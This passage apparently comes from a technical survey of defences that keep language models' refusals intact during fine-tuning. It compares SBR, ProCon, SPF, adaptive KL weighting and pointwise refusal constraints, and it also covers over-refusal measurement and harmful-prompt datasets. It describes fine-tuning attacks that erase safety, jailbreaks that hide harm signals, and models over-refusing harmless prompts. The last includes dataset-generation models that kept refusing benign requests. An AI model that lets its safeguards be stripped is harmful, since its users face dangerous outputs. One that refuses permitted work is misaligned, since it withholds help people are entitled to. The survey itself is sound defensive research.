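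Du and colleagues found, apparently to the contrary, that ProCon gives lower attack success rates when it penalises all layers instead of only the last. The rates were 48.3% on Llama 2, 69.7% on Llama 3 and 46.1% on Qwen2 with the last-layer penalty, and 28.8%, 62.7% and 36.3% with the penalty on all layers. The two results are compatible. ProCon uses the state that enters each layer, so its "last layer" penalty applies to the final layer's input, whereas SBR's applies to its output. ProCon also constrains one number on the customer's examples, whereas SBR constrains the whole vector on harmful prompts. Summing over all layers at the same weight also makes ProCon's total penalty stronger.

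### What the anchors leave unconstrained

Lu and colleagues divided BeaverTails into separate parts for the harmful training examples, the anchors and the 1,000 test prompts. This rules out memorisation of the test prompts, but the three parts still share the same style and range of topics. The published pool of 24 anchors and the published sample of harmful training examples both include requests about explosives and illegal drugs. The classifier that scores the responses also comes from the BeaverTails project. The experiment therefore shows, surprisingly, that one harmful prompt can protect against others of its kind, but it doesn't test whether that protection extends to malicious coding requests or prompts in another language.

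The penalty also stops at the end of the prompt. It constrains the state from which the model chooses its first token, but not the states at later positions. Those positions cannot use the constrained vector directly, because each token in a transformer attends to the inputs that earlier tokens passed into a layer, and this vector is the output of the last layer. SBR can therefore influence the rest of the response only through the first token and the weights that all positions share.

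This was enough in the experiments because the classifier judged whole responses and flagged few of them. A KL penalty at the same position gave far less protection in tests by Tian and colleagues, though their customer data were entirely harmful. The form of the penalty may also matter, because SBR's squared error corrects the state more strongly the further it moves, while Tian and colleagues' KL penalty weakens as refusals become rare. Nobody has compared the two penalties on the same model and data.

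The state before the response appears to carry much of the relevant information. *Learning to Stay Safe* reports that a linear classifier can predict harmful behaviour from the hidden states before generation begins, and one version of its safety critic works this way. But *HARC* (2026), which trains models to resist jailbreaks, reports that some jailbreaks suppress the signal of harm while the model processes the prompt, so that it appears only once the model has started to answer. HARC therefore applies its loss at response positions as well as at the prompt. Lu and colleagues do not claim that SBR protects against jailbreaks, and adding response positions to its loss would require stored responses as well as stored prompts.

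## How the penalty competes with task learning and how its weight is set

A safety penalty reduces task performance only where the task and the refusals require different values for the same weights, and the size of the reduction varies widely between methods. Raising $\lambda$ from 50 to 200 in Safety Bottleneck Regularization lowered accuracy by little more than a point, while ProCon's strong penalty held back task learning until Du and colleagues limited it to a warm-up.

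### A worked trade-off

Suppose a model has just two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$, both zero before fine-tuning. The task needs both to be 1, and safe behaviour needs $b$ to stay at 0:

$$L_{\text{task}}=\tfrac12\left[(a-1)^2+(b-1)^2\right],\qquad L_{\text{safe}}=\tfrac12 b^2.$$

At the minimum of $L_{\text{task}}+\lambda L_{\text{safe}}$, both derivatives are zero. This gives $a-1=0$ and $(b-1)+\lambda b=0$, so $a=1$ and $b=1/(1+\lambda)$.

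| $\lambda$ | $a$ | $b$ | Task loss | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.004 | 0.413 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.005 |

The safety penalty keeps only the shared parameter $b$ from reaching its ideal value for the task. The other parameter reaches its ideal value at any penalty weight $\lambda$, so even when $\lambda$ is enormous, training can still remove half of the original task loss of 1.

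A small penalty lowers the safety loss with little harm to the task. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.1 cuts the safety loss by 0.087 and adds 0.004 to the task loss, while raising it from 1 to 9 cuts the safety loss by 0.12 and adds 0.28 to the task loss. At the optimum for a given $\lambda$, a further small cut in the safety loss raises the task loss by about $\lambda$ times the size of that cut. The later cuts may also bring no benefit. If this model refuses whenever $b$ is at most 0.5, then $\lambda=1$ is enough, and a higher value harms the task without producing more refusals. Real refusals may well have a threshold like this, since Guo and colleagues found that the tendency to refuse only has to outweigh the tendency to comply.

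Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals when there is no trade-off between the task and safety. If the task loss is instead $\tfrac12(a+b-1)^2$, only the sum of $a$ and $b$ matters. Training from zero without the penalty moves both equally and stops at 0.5 each, with a safety loss of 0.125. Training with any positive $\lambda$ leads to $a=1$, $b=0$, where both losses are zero. A model with billions of weights probably has many ways to learn to sort film reviews, and a penalty can steer it to one that preserves refusals. Weaker refusals after fine-tuning without a penalty therefore don't prove that the task requires weakening them.

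When the training data are harmful, the task and the penalty reward opposite answers to the same kind of prompt. Suppose the customer's examples teach the model to answer a harmful prompt and the safety set teaches it to refuse. If $q$ is the probability of refusing and the model can only answer or refuse, the combined loss is $-\log(1-q)-\lambda\log q$, which is lowest at $q=\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=1$ the model refuses half the time, and refusing 99% of the time requires $\lambda=99$. Extra parameters don't help unless the model can tell the customer's harmful prompts from those in the safety set.

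When the fine-tuning examples are harmful, the penalty interferes with task learning by keeping the model from learning harmful answers, which is what the provider wants. When researchers mix harmful examples into film reviews, they measure accuracy only on the reviews. A defence can then seem to have no effect on task learning because it limits what the model learns from the harmful examples and barely affects what it learns from the reviews.

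### A theory of the trade-off

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derive limits on how much safety and capability a model can lose in fine-tuning. They define the safety gap as the model's cross-entropy on the original safety-training data minus the lowest value any model could reach. A gap of zero means the model produces the original safe responses exactly as often as they occur in that data. The capability gap is the same quantity for the customer's task.

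The developer may not have the original safety data, so the penalty uses a substitute safety set. Chen and colleagues assume that log-probabilities stay within some bound $C$ and that the model is flexible enough to represent the responses in all the datasets. For the model that minimises the penalised loss, they show that the safety gap is at most $2C/\lambda$ plus terms that grow with the difference between the original safety data and the substitute. They also show that

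$$\text{capability gap}\;\le\;\lambda\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{both}}\hat D(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat\mu(x)\,\Vert\,\mu_{\text{task}}(x)\big).$$

The sum covers only prompts that occur in both the safety set and the task data. $\hat D(x)$ is the share of the safety set with prompt $x$, and $\hat\mu(x)$ and $\mu_{\text{task}}(x)$ are the distributions of responses to $x$ in the safety set and the task data.

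The proof compares the trained model with a hypothetical one that gives the task data's answers on every task prompt and the safety set's answers on all other prompts. The hypothetical model has no capability gap, and it falls short on the safety set only for prompts that also occur in the task data. Because the trained model minimises the task loss plus $\lambda$ times the safety loss, its capability gap is at most $\lambda$ times that shortfall. If a tenth of the safety set also occurs in the task data, and the two sets' responses to those prompts diverge by 2 nats, the limit is $0.2\lambda$.

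With no shared prompts, the limit is zero however large $\lambda$ is. A set of school mathematics problems contains no harmful prompts, so the theorem implies that protecting refusals doesn't hurt performance on such a task. The theorem assumes that the imaginary model exists, meaning that one set of weights can do both jobs perfectly. The worked example breaks that assumption, because $b$ can't be 0 and 1 at once. The theory therefore covers only competition over prompts, and any loss of performance on an ordinary benign task has to come from competition over weights or from imperfect training. At the other extreme, a KL penalty on the customer's own prompts makes every prompt shared and can block a task completely, as happened with one arithmetic task.

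The limit on the safety gap is less informative. The gap on the substitute data can never exceed $C$, so a limit of $2C/\lambda$ adds information only when $\lambda$ is above 2, and the trade-off experiment used weights from 0.1 to 0.9. (The paper also states the bound on log-probabilities as an upper limit, which always holds, but the proof requires a lower limit.) The mismatch terms are more useful in practice because they support choosing a safety set whose prompts and responses resemble those in the original safety training. This is a reason to use refusals written by the reference model.

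Chen and colleagues also analyse limiting how far the weights can move, which needs no safety data. If the safety loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then staying within a distance $r$ adds at most $Lr$ to the safety gap. This bound is helpful only if $L$ is small. The experiments in *Safety Anchor* suggest that it isn't, because refusals disappeared within a distance of 1. In the matching result for the task, the guaranteed improvement doesn't depend on $r$. That result can't hold for very small $r$, because its proof relies on a gradient step that has to fit within the permitted distance.

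The experiments support the general pattern, but they contain no refusals. Chen and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B on Orca, a set of general instructions with answers from GPT-4, which they treated as the safety data. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on other datasets. A larger $\lambda$ preserved more of the Orca training but left a larger capability gap. The gap was smallest for code-editing data, whose prompts have little in common with Orca's, and larger for Alpaca, whose prompts are similar. As a substitute for Orca, Alpaca prompts worked better with GPT-4's answers than with an older model's. Limiting how far the weights could move preserved the Orca training well but held back learning of the new task more than the penalty did. These results are about retaining earlier training in general, and refusals may behave differently because so much depends on their first few tokens.

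### Removing the conflict between gradients

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compare two gradients step by step during training: the gradient of the task loss and a safety gradient computed from harmful prompts paired with refusals. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, a step that improves the task makes the refusals less likely.

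On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the safety gradient strongly opposed the gradient from harmful examples. Its cosine with the gradients from mathematics and code fluctuated around zero and was often negative. Zhang and colleagues describe these benign gradients as mostly conflicting with safety, but the conflict was much weaker than with harmful data, and some benign steps helped safety.

They also found that the safety gradient is concentrated in a few directions. In each weight matrix, the ten strongest directions accounted for 85% to 90% of the gradient's squared size across three models, compared with 32% to 48% for mathematics and code. A single harmful prompt with a refusal gave nearly the same main directions as a full batch, with an overlap above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

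Part of this may be because refusals are short and similar to each other. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, one per token, so the gradient from a thirty-token example can span at most thirty directions, while a batch of long, varied solutions can span more. Comparing refusals with short, uniform answers unrelated to safety would show how much of the effect is specific to refusals.

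Their method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), removes the conflict instead of adding a penalty. At each step the program

1. computes the task gradient $G_{\text{task}}$ on a batch of the customer's data and the safety gradient on one fixed example;
2. uses the task gradient unchanged if their inner product is zero or positive;
3. otherwise finds the $k$ strongest directions of the safety gradient in each weight matrix, sets them as the columns of $U$, and updates the weights with $G_{\text{task}}-UU^\top G_{\text{task}}$.

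In two dimensions, suppose the safety gradient is $(0,2)$ and the task gradient is $(3,-1)$. Their inner product is $-2$, so the program drops the second component and uses $(3,0)$. It would leave a task gradient of $(3,1)$ unchanged. The safety set contains one fixed example, a generic question about getting round safety checks paired with a two-sentence refusal.

Zhang and colleagues trained for five epochs and measured attack success on HEx-PHI, a public set of 300 harmful prompts that grew out of the work of Qi and colleagues. These are the results for two of their three models:

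| Fine-tuning data | Model | Attack success before (%) | Plain (%) | SPF (%) | Task score, plain | Task score, SPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | Llama 3.1 | 1.5 | 95.5 | 1.9 | – | – |
| 100 harmful examples | Mistral | 23.6 | 98.5 | 24.0 | – | – |
| Mathematics | Llama 3.1 | 1.5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 84.9 | 84.7 |
| Mathematics | Mistral | 23.6 | 29.4 | 1.8 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| Database queries | Llama 3.1 | 1.5 | 28.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 98.0 |
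| Database queries | Mistral | 23.6 | 34.5 | 4.2 | 85.6 | 85.1 |

If these results hold up, benign tasks like these involve very little trade-off between the penalty and task learning. They look like the second version of the worked example, where the task can be learned just as well without changing $b$.

In the harmful-data rows, SPF returns each model almost exactly to its starting rate, as expected. The drop for Mistral on mathematics, from 23.6% to 1.8%, is harder to explain. SPF never moves the weights along the safety gradient, so refusals can improve only when the task gradient happens to favor them, which is the explanation Zhang and colleagues give. The drop seems large for such an indirect cause, especially since plain training on the same data made the model less safe.

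SPF has no $\lambda$, but $k$ plays a similar role. When Llama was fine-tuned on a mix of mathematics and harmful examples, $k=10$ was enough to stop almost all unsafe responses. Mathematics accuracy fell gradually as $k$ grew, and the drop was noticeable at 100 or 1,000. Zhang and colleagues recommend a $k$ of 10 to 20, which adds a modest amount of computation. In their comparison, SPF took 1.61 GPU-hours and plain fine-tuning took 1.26.

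The fall in accuracy at large $k$ suggests that task learning also uses the safety directions. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) argues more generally that the directions in weight space that strengthen safe behaviour also strengthen useful behaviour, so no projection can cleanly separate the two. SPF can work without a clean separation because it removes only a few directions, and only at steps where the safety and task gradients conflict. But its proof that task learning hardly slows down relies on something similar, since it treats the safety directions as random and independent of the task gradient. Under that assumption, removing 10 directions out of 4,096 would lose about 0.24% of the gradient's squared size. The SPF paper's own measurements contradict the assumption of independence, because they show the two gradients conflicting.

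SPF's safety guarantee assumes that each update is at right angles to the safety gradient, but the experiments used AdamW, which rescales every entry of the gradient and mixes in earlier gradients. The actual step can therefore point partly along the directions that SPF removed, a case the guarantee doesn't cover.

Results from Guo and colleagues and from Ham and colleagues also cast doubt on gradient conflict as the main reason refusals weaken. Steps that don't conflict at first order can still add up to damage because the loss surface is curved. SPF may succeed because it recomputes the safety gradient at every step and so corrects for this damage, whatever the original cause.

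### Fixed weights

The usual way to choose $\lambda$ is to train with several values and pick one. Zhang and colleagues did this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for four tasks and found that the best range depended on the task. The range was wide for code generation and narrow for mathematics, and some of the ranges barely overlapped. (Their formula and description are inconsistent about which loss the weight multiplies, but this doesn't affect the comparison between tasks.) A provider with thousands of customers can't repeat this search for each of them, and a weight that works for one job may be wrong for the next.

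Attack success also rises with training length. With refusals mixed into the database-query data, the attack success rate on Llama was 20.0% after 5 epochs, 28.0% after 10 and 38.5% after 20. Plain fine-tuning gave 28.5%, 36.4% and 45.0%. The same thing happens in the worked example, where $b$ starts at 0 and climbs towards the compromise value $1/(1+\lambda)$, so a short run stops before reaching it. A weight tuned on short runs may therefore be too low for long ones.

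*Learning to Stay Safe* includes a small sweep on purely harmful data, with task and KL weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. With 0.9 on the task and 0.1 on the KL term ($\lambda\approx0.11$), the attack success rate was above 89%. With the weights reversed ($\lambda=9$), it was 9.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and 6.7% for Llama-3.2-3B, the lowest rates in the sweep.

### A weight that follows the predicted risk

The main method in *Learning to Stay Safe* moves between these two extremes during training. A safety critic gives each batch a risk score $s$ between 0 and 1, and the loss is

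$$(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{task}}+\beta\,L_{\text{KL}},\qquad \beta=0.1+0.8\,s.$$

The equivalent penalty weight is $\lambda=\beta/(1-\beta)$, which is 0.11 at a score of 0, 1 at a score of 0.5, and 9 at a score of 1. Because the two weights add up to one, raising the score from 0 to 1 also cuts the weight of the task loss from 0.9 to 0.1. Suspicious examples therefore have little effect on task learning, which is similar to removing them with the filter of Ham and colleagues. The critic is either a linear classifier on the hidden states or a separate language model that rates responses. The classifier adds almost no training time and the separate model adds about 18%, but either roughly doubles memory use.

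After 20 passes through 300 harmful examples, plain fine-tuning left five models with attack success rates of about 97%. The adaptive rule kept the rates between 1.7% and 9.1%, and the constrained fine-tuning of Qi and colleagues kept them between 4.3% and 14.0%. The adaptive rule had the lower rate on four models and tied on the fifth. The comparison is not exact, because constrained fine-tuning updated all the weights and the adaptive rule used LoRA.

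The training examples came from HEx-PHI, which has only 300 prompts and was also the test set, so the test apparently reused the training prompts. Results are more reassuring on four other sets of harmful prompts, where an average of 1.5% to 10.5% of responses were harmful with the adaptive rule and 2.7% to 14.3% with constrained fine-tuning.

In *Learning to Stay Safe*, a fixed KL weight of 0.9 worked about as well as the adaptive rule on the same harmful data. Attack success rates on the two small models were 9.3% and 6.7% with the fixed weight, and 9.1% and 6.7% with the adaptive rule. If every example is harmful, the critic's risk estimate should be high at almost every step, so the adaptive rule acts as a fixed weight near its ceiling. The headline experiment therefore shows that a strong KL penalty works, but gives little evidence that adapting it helps. This is the best reason to doubt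 the paper's conclusion that the trade-off between safety and usefulness is not fundamental and results from training objectives that don't adapt.

Adapting could help when harmful and benign examples are mixed. *Learning to Stay Safe* tested this by adding 1% to 9% harmful examples to Alpaca data. These are averages over the five models and five mixtures, where the win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's response to a baseline:

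| Method | Attack success (%) | Win rate on Alpaca (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 83.2 | 71.3 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 7.4 | 68.2 |
| Adaptive rule | 3.9 | 69.3 |

The adaptive rule did better than constrained fine-tuning on both measures but still scored two points below plain fine-tuning, so it reduced the trade-off without eliminating it. The comparison lacks the obvious control, a fixed weight of 0.9. The safety figures also need checking before anyone relies on them. For three of the models, the two defences differ by exactly 4.00 points in 14 of 15 cases, which separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce.

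Fine-tuning on GSM8K seems to have gone wrong. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 79.4% before training, 73.6% after plain fine-tuning and 77.2% with the adaptive rule, and three of the other four models also got worse at mathematics after training. A penalty that stopped all learning would have done best on these four models, so their results are not a fair test of the trade-off between the penalty and task learning. Zhang and colleagues raised the same Llama model from 76.7% to 84.9% on GSM8K with a lower learning rate and five epochs.

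This rule may set the penalty too low when the data are purely benign. The critic finds no harmful examples and lowers $\lambda$ to about 0.11. In the worked example, that leaves $b$ at 0.9 and the safety loss at 0.405, close to the result with no penalty. *Learning to Stay Safe* reports that the rule still reduced attack success after fine-tuning on GSM8K, so real models may be easier to protect than the example suggests. But scoring the data's harmfulness doesn't measure how much the model's refusals have weakened. To measure that, the program would have to check the model's responses to a safety set during training.

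Safety Bottleneck Regularization matched the average task score of plain fine-tuning with a fixed weight, so a penalty can preserve task performance without an adaptive weight. What the penalty compares, and on which prompts, seems to matter at least as much as whether its weight changes.

### Requiring a refusal probability for each prompt

A developer usually cares about whether the model refuses, and $\lambda$ controls that only indirectly. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, let the developer state the requirement itself. Training keeps the model as close as possible to a helpful starting model, measured by KL divergence on ordinary instructions, subject to two conditions:

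$$p_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid h)\ge\tau_{\text{harmful}}\ \text{ for every harmful prompt } h,$$

$$p_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid x)\le\tau_{\text{harmless}}\ \text{ for every harmless prompt } x.$$

Pointwise constraints must be met on each prompt separately, whereas a constraint on the average can hide failures. If a model always refuses 90 harmful prompts and always answers another 10, its average refusal probability is 0.9, so it would meet a required average of 0.9 despite the 10 failures.

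The program still uses penalty weights internally, but it sets them itself and gives every prompt its own. For a harmful prompt $j$ with refusal probability $p_j$, the formula that Hounie and colleagues use (an augmented Lagrangian) amounts to a penalty weight of

$$w_j=\max\{0,\ \lambda_j+2\alpha(\tau_{\text{harmful}}-p_j)\}.$$

The multiplier $\lambda_j$ starts at a value such as zero, rises while the prompt falls short of the requirement, and drops when the prompt exceeds it. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly the multiplier responds.

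Suppose the requirement is 0.9 and $\alpha=5$. A prompt that the model refuses with probability 0.99 gets a weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the update. A prompt at 0.60 gets a weight of 3. If the multiplier then rises to 3 and the probability has reached only 0.80, the weight becomes 4. Difficult prompts therefore get large weights, while easy ones stop affecting training. In the worked example, this would correspond to finding that $b=0.5$ is safe enough and stopping there.

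Some requirements may be impossible to meet, or may hurt task performance too much. Hounie and colleagues therefore also test a relaxed version that lets each prompt miss the requirement by an amount $u_j$, with a penalty proportional to $\beta u_j^2$. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the adaptive rule.) A small $\beta$ permits larger shortfalls, and a very large $\beta$ restores the strict requirement.

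They tested the method on a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, which they had made helpful but not safe by training it on 1,000 long Alpaca examples. The safety set had 12,000 examples from BeaverTails. These are selected settings from a larger sweep:

| Method | KL from the starting model | Responses classed as harmless (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 5 | 1.9 | 71 |
| Average constraint, first setting | 0.37 | 53 |
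| Average constraint, second setting | 5 | 78 |
| Pointwise constraints | 0.20 | 96 |
| Relaxed, $\beta=20$ | 0.12 | 77 |
| Relaxed, $\beta=10$ | 0.087 | 60 |

The pointwise version was the safest and stayed closer to the starting model than any unrelaxed alternative. It refused all the harmful prompts in a held-out part of BeaverTails, while its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by about 5%. With average constraints and other baselines, the win rate fell by about 9% to reach the same refusal rate. The average constraint's results were unstable, with a spread of 30 points around the 78%.

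The gain came mostly from the worst cases. Among the 5% of test prompts that fell furthest short of their requirement, the average shortfall was 0.32 with a fixed weight, 0.31 with an average constraint and 0.09 with pointwise constraints. In a separate experiment on ranking search results, raising a fixed weight improved the typical example but left the largest violations almost unchanged. A single $\lambda$ is limited because it gives the prompts that most need a stronger penalty the same weight as the ones the model already refuses.

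The experiment taught refusals to an unsafe model, so it is only indirect evidence about preserving them. A fine-tuning provider would have to replace the KL objective with the customer's task loss, and could perhaps base each prompt's required probability on the reference model's refusal probability. A required probability is also sensitive to wording, because the safety set pairs each harmful prompt with a standard refusal. For a 20-token refusal, a probability of 0.9 means an average of about 0.995 per token, so a model that refuses reliably but in varied language would fall short. The developer must still choose the thresholds, $\alpha$ and perhaps $\beta$, though Hounie and colleagues found that $\alpha$ made little difference.

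### Measuring over-refusal

The limit on refusing harmless prompts is unusual among these methods, since most penalties only push the model towards refusal or preserve its existing refusal behaviour. Researchers most often use XSTest to check whether a penalty has made the model refuse too many harmless prompts.

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2024) built XSTest from 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, plus 200 harmful prompts for contrast. A person or a judge model sorts each response into full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. The over-refusal rate is the share of the 250 harmless prompts that the model refuses, though papers differ in whether they count partial refusals. This rate would be misleading without results on the harmful prompts, because a model that answers everything would have an over-refusal rate of zero.

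With 250 prompts, small differences in refusal rate could easily be due to chance. A model that refuses 10 of them has a refusal rate of 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 7%. With 50 prompts, as Bianchi and colleagues used, the interval for the same rate would be about 1% to 13%.

Task accuracy misses over-refusal because the test items look like the training data. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, and if four of them contained an alarming word and the model refused all four, its accuracy would fall by 0.3 percentage points. The same model might refuse half of XSTest. The over-cautious model of Bianchi and colleagues showed a similar pattern, with almost no change in its accuracy on yes-or-no questions. Multiple-choice tests of general knowledge often miss over-refusal too, because the scoring program may only compare the probabilities of the answer letters, so the model cannot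 refuse. Task accuracy would reveal over-refusal for a customer whose data are full of alarming text, such as a moderation service that labels toxic messages.

SPF reduced attack success on Mistral far below its level before fine-tuning. The main tables of Zhang and colleagues also report task scores and general knowledge tests, but neither would show whether the model had simply become more likely to refuse. Hounie and colleagues address this problem directly by limiting refusals, but their limit applies to Alpaca instructions, few of which resemble harmful prompts. Adding prompts in the style of XSTest to the harmless set would make this limit a stricter safeguard, provided that the developer kept the test prompts themselves out of training.

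The refusal rate on harmless prompts should be compared with the reference model's rate, because that model may already refuse some of them. It should also be compared with the rate after fine-tuning without the penalty, because fine-tuning alone can change it, as it did in Tian and colleagues' experiments.

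## How harmful-prompt datasets are made

Building a safety dataset requires deciding what counts as harmful, collecting prompts, labeling them and writing refusals. Most research on safety penalties reuses a few public collections from 2022 to 2024, which were often built for other purposes.

### From categories to prompts

A harmful-prompt dataset usually starts with a policy that lists the kinds of harm a model shouldn't assist. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses 13 categories in four groups: privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. To vary the prompts, it adds a handwritten list of narrower topics under each category, such as discrimination over immigration status. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses 14 categories, and *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a later dataset from the same group at Peking University, uses 19. More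 categories don't necessarily mean wider coverage, because they overlap. In PKU-SafeRLHF, for example, the labels for economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55.

One way to collect prompts is red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to red-team Anthropic's models, and collected 38,961 conversations. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the conversations. Some workers reused a template and changed a word or two each time, because they earned more by finishing more tasks. The collection is therefore less varied than its size suggests.

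Harmful prompts can also come from logs of real chatbot conversations, where nobody was paid to misbehave. Rao and colleagues took 944 harmful and 944 harmless prompts from two public collections of such conversations. These were a tiny part of their data, but leaving them out lowered their safety classifier's F1 score by 10.3 points on a test set of real user prompts. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts the classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The drop suggests that prompts written by models and paid workers differ from what users type.

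Most of the newer prompts come from language models. Rao and colleagues gave GPT-4 a category, a description and a narrow topic, and asked for several realistic requests. They also had it write harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, following the categories of XSTest. For PKU-SafeRLHF, one 70-billion-parameter model wrote 63.6% of the prompts and a model without safety training wrote another 14.0%. The generating model had to write three versions of each prompt, ranging from minor to severe harm. Language models can easily write prompts for any listed category, but they are unlikely to reveal a kind of harm that nobody listed.

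Generated prompts often repeat each other, so the next step is to remove duplicates. Rao and colleagues used MinHash, a fast way to estimate the share of short text fragments that two prompts have in common, and set the threshold at 0.5. If two prompts have ten distinct fragments each and share seven, the overlap is 7 out of 13, or 0.54, and one prompt is removed. If they share six, the overlap is 6 out of 14, or 0.43, and both stay. A paraphrase that shares few words with the original prompt passes this filter, so a set can still contain many versions of the same request.

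### Labels and their errors

Annotators can label the prompt, the response or the two together. BeaverTails labels the two together, so a pair with a harmful question counts as safe if the response removes the risk, whether or not the response is a refusal.

Ji and colleagues first asked workers to judge safety and rank the responses in a single step, but rejected every batch from the first two weeks. Workers and researchers disagreed about sensitive topics such as gun control and marijuana legalisation, and about whether a factual error makes a response harmful. The team then split the safety judgement into 14 yes-or-no questions, one per category. Over two months, agreement with the researchers' standard rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

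Agreement among the workers was 81.68% on whether a pair was safe. Since about 55% of the labels were "unsafe", two workers would agree about half the time by chance. If the 81.68% refers to pairs of workers, it corresponds to a kappa of about 0.63, where kappa measures agreement and is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees. In Anthropic's data, kappa was 0.32 for rating an attack's success on a five-point scale, and at most 0.55 for a yes or no. In the WildGuard test set, it was 0.55 for harmful prompts, 0.50 for harmful responses and 0.72 for refusals. People agree more readily on whether a response is a refusal than on whether it is harmful, which helps anyone checking the targets of a safety set.

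Models do much of the labelling too. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to check generated examples, then compared 500 of its labels with the majority view of human annotators. The labels matched on 92% of prompts, 82% of responses and 95% of refusal labels. For the user logs, they relied on OpenAI's moderation service. In tests by Ji and colleagues on PKU-SafeRLHF, 96% of the question-answer pairs that this service flagged were harmful, but it flagged only 5% of the harmful pairs. On prompts alone in the WildGuard test set, its F1 score was only 12.1%. Dataset builders can probably trust the service's harmful labels but can infer very little from its harmless ones.

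The effect of a moderation model's errors depends on how much of the data is harmful. Huang and colleagues measured 7.71% false negatives and 3.64% false positives for the BeaverTails moderation model. If a provider used it to select safe answers from 10,000 question-answer pairs, 55% of them harmful as in BeaverTails, it would let through 424 harmful pairs and 4,336 harmless ones, so 8.9% of the selected answers would be harmful. If only 500 of the 10,000 pairs were harmful, that share would fall to 0.4%, but 43% of the pairs the model rejected would be harmless. A safety set often needs only a few hundred examples, so a person could read all of them.

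Borderline cases are the hardest to classify, for models as well as people. Ji and colleagues trained a classifier to sort pairs by severity of harm. It correctly identified 85% of the moderate cases and 64% of the severe ones, but only 47% of the minor ones. Barely half of the pairs it labeled minor were actually minor.

### Who writes the refusals

A person can write a refusal that fits the request, explains the problem and suggests a safe alternative. The BeaverTails guidelines rank such responses above a bare refusal. But writing them takes time, and the writers have to read every harmful prompt.

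Having another model write the responses is much cheaper than having people write them. Rao and colleagues sent each prompt to a group of models twice, once with an added instruction to refuse and once with an instruction to comply. They then used GPT-4 to label the responses and recategorise any that did not follow the added instruction. The models kept refusing harmless prompts, so to get enough helpful answers, the researchers had to tell them that the request was harmless. The same tendency to refuse could easily affect the harmless half of any machine-written safety dataset.

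The easiest option is to pair every prompt with the same stock refusal, as in SafeHold. This guarantees a clean refusal but teaches the model only one wording.

The reference model can also write its own refusals, but whether it should depends on the penalty. Cross-entropy works with refusals from any source, though unfamiliar wording changes the model more. If a refusal has 20 tokens and the reference model gives each one a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 2.1 before fine-tuning starts. If someone else's wording of the same length gets 0.3 per token, the loss is about 24, and much of the early training goes into learning the new phrasing. With cross-entropy, the reference model's own refusals are therefore suitable for preserving its behaviour, while refusals from a person or a safer model are suitable when the reference model answers prompts it should refuse.

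For a KL penalty, the reference model's own refusals are usually the best responses to pair with harmful prompts. The penalty takes its targets from the reference model's token probabilities and uses the stored response only as context. Those probabilities describe the model's normal behaviour when it wrote the refusal itself, but with a refusal from another source, the penalty preserves how the model continues text it would rarely produce. Better-written refusals can't correct a reference model that is more likely to answer a harmful prompt than refuse it, because the KL target for the first token doesn't depend on the stored response.

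### The collections in common use

Four of the collections contain responses as well as prompts, which makes them usable for training:

| Collection | Size | Source of the prompts | Source of the responses | Harm categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's red-team data (2022) | 38,961 conversations | Crowdworkers | Anthropic's models, with and without safety training | 20 tags, on a small sample |
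| BeaverTails (2023) | 16,851 prompts, 99,734 question-answer pairs | Anthropic's data and a Chinese safety set | Alpaca-7B | 14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (2024) | 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-answer pairs | Mostly models | Three Alpaca models | 19, with three levels of severity |
| WildGuardMix (2024) | 86,759 training items, 5,299 test items | GPT-4, user logs and earlier datasets | Several models, including GPT-4 | 13 |

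BeaverTails is often described as having 333,963 question-answer pairs, but that number counts annotations. Each distinct pair received 3.34 on average.

BeaverTails was also not designed as a set of refusals. Its responses come from Alpaca-7B, a model with little safety training, and "safe" means only that the annotators saw no risk. For example, the guidelines class a response that describes the wrong event entirely as safe, because the mistake has nothing to do with safety, law or morality. Ji and colleagues also generated the responses with a lot of randomness to vary them, which produced some garbled text (PKU-SafeRLHF has 32% less). These defects may well explain why *DataRx* found that adding more BeaverTails examples made models less safe. Huang and colleagues ran some of their experiments on BeaverTails-refusal, a version derived by another group.

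Anthropic's workers attacked a model over several turns, but Ji and colleagues kept only the opening question and added context when it seemed incomplete. An opening question can be harmless by itself, so training a model to refuse all of them might encourage it to refuse harmless requests.

BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF have a CC BY-NC 4.0 licence, which allows only non-commercial use, so a company that sells fine-tuning would probably need permission to train customers' models on either dataset. The BeaverTails paper lists Anthropic's data under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use. Rao and colleagues planned to release WildGuardMix under terms that restrict its use.

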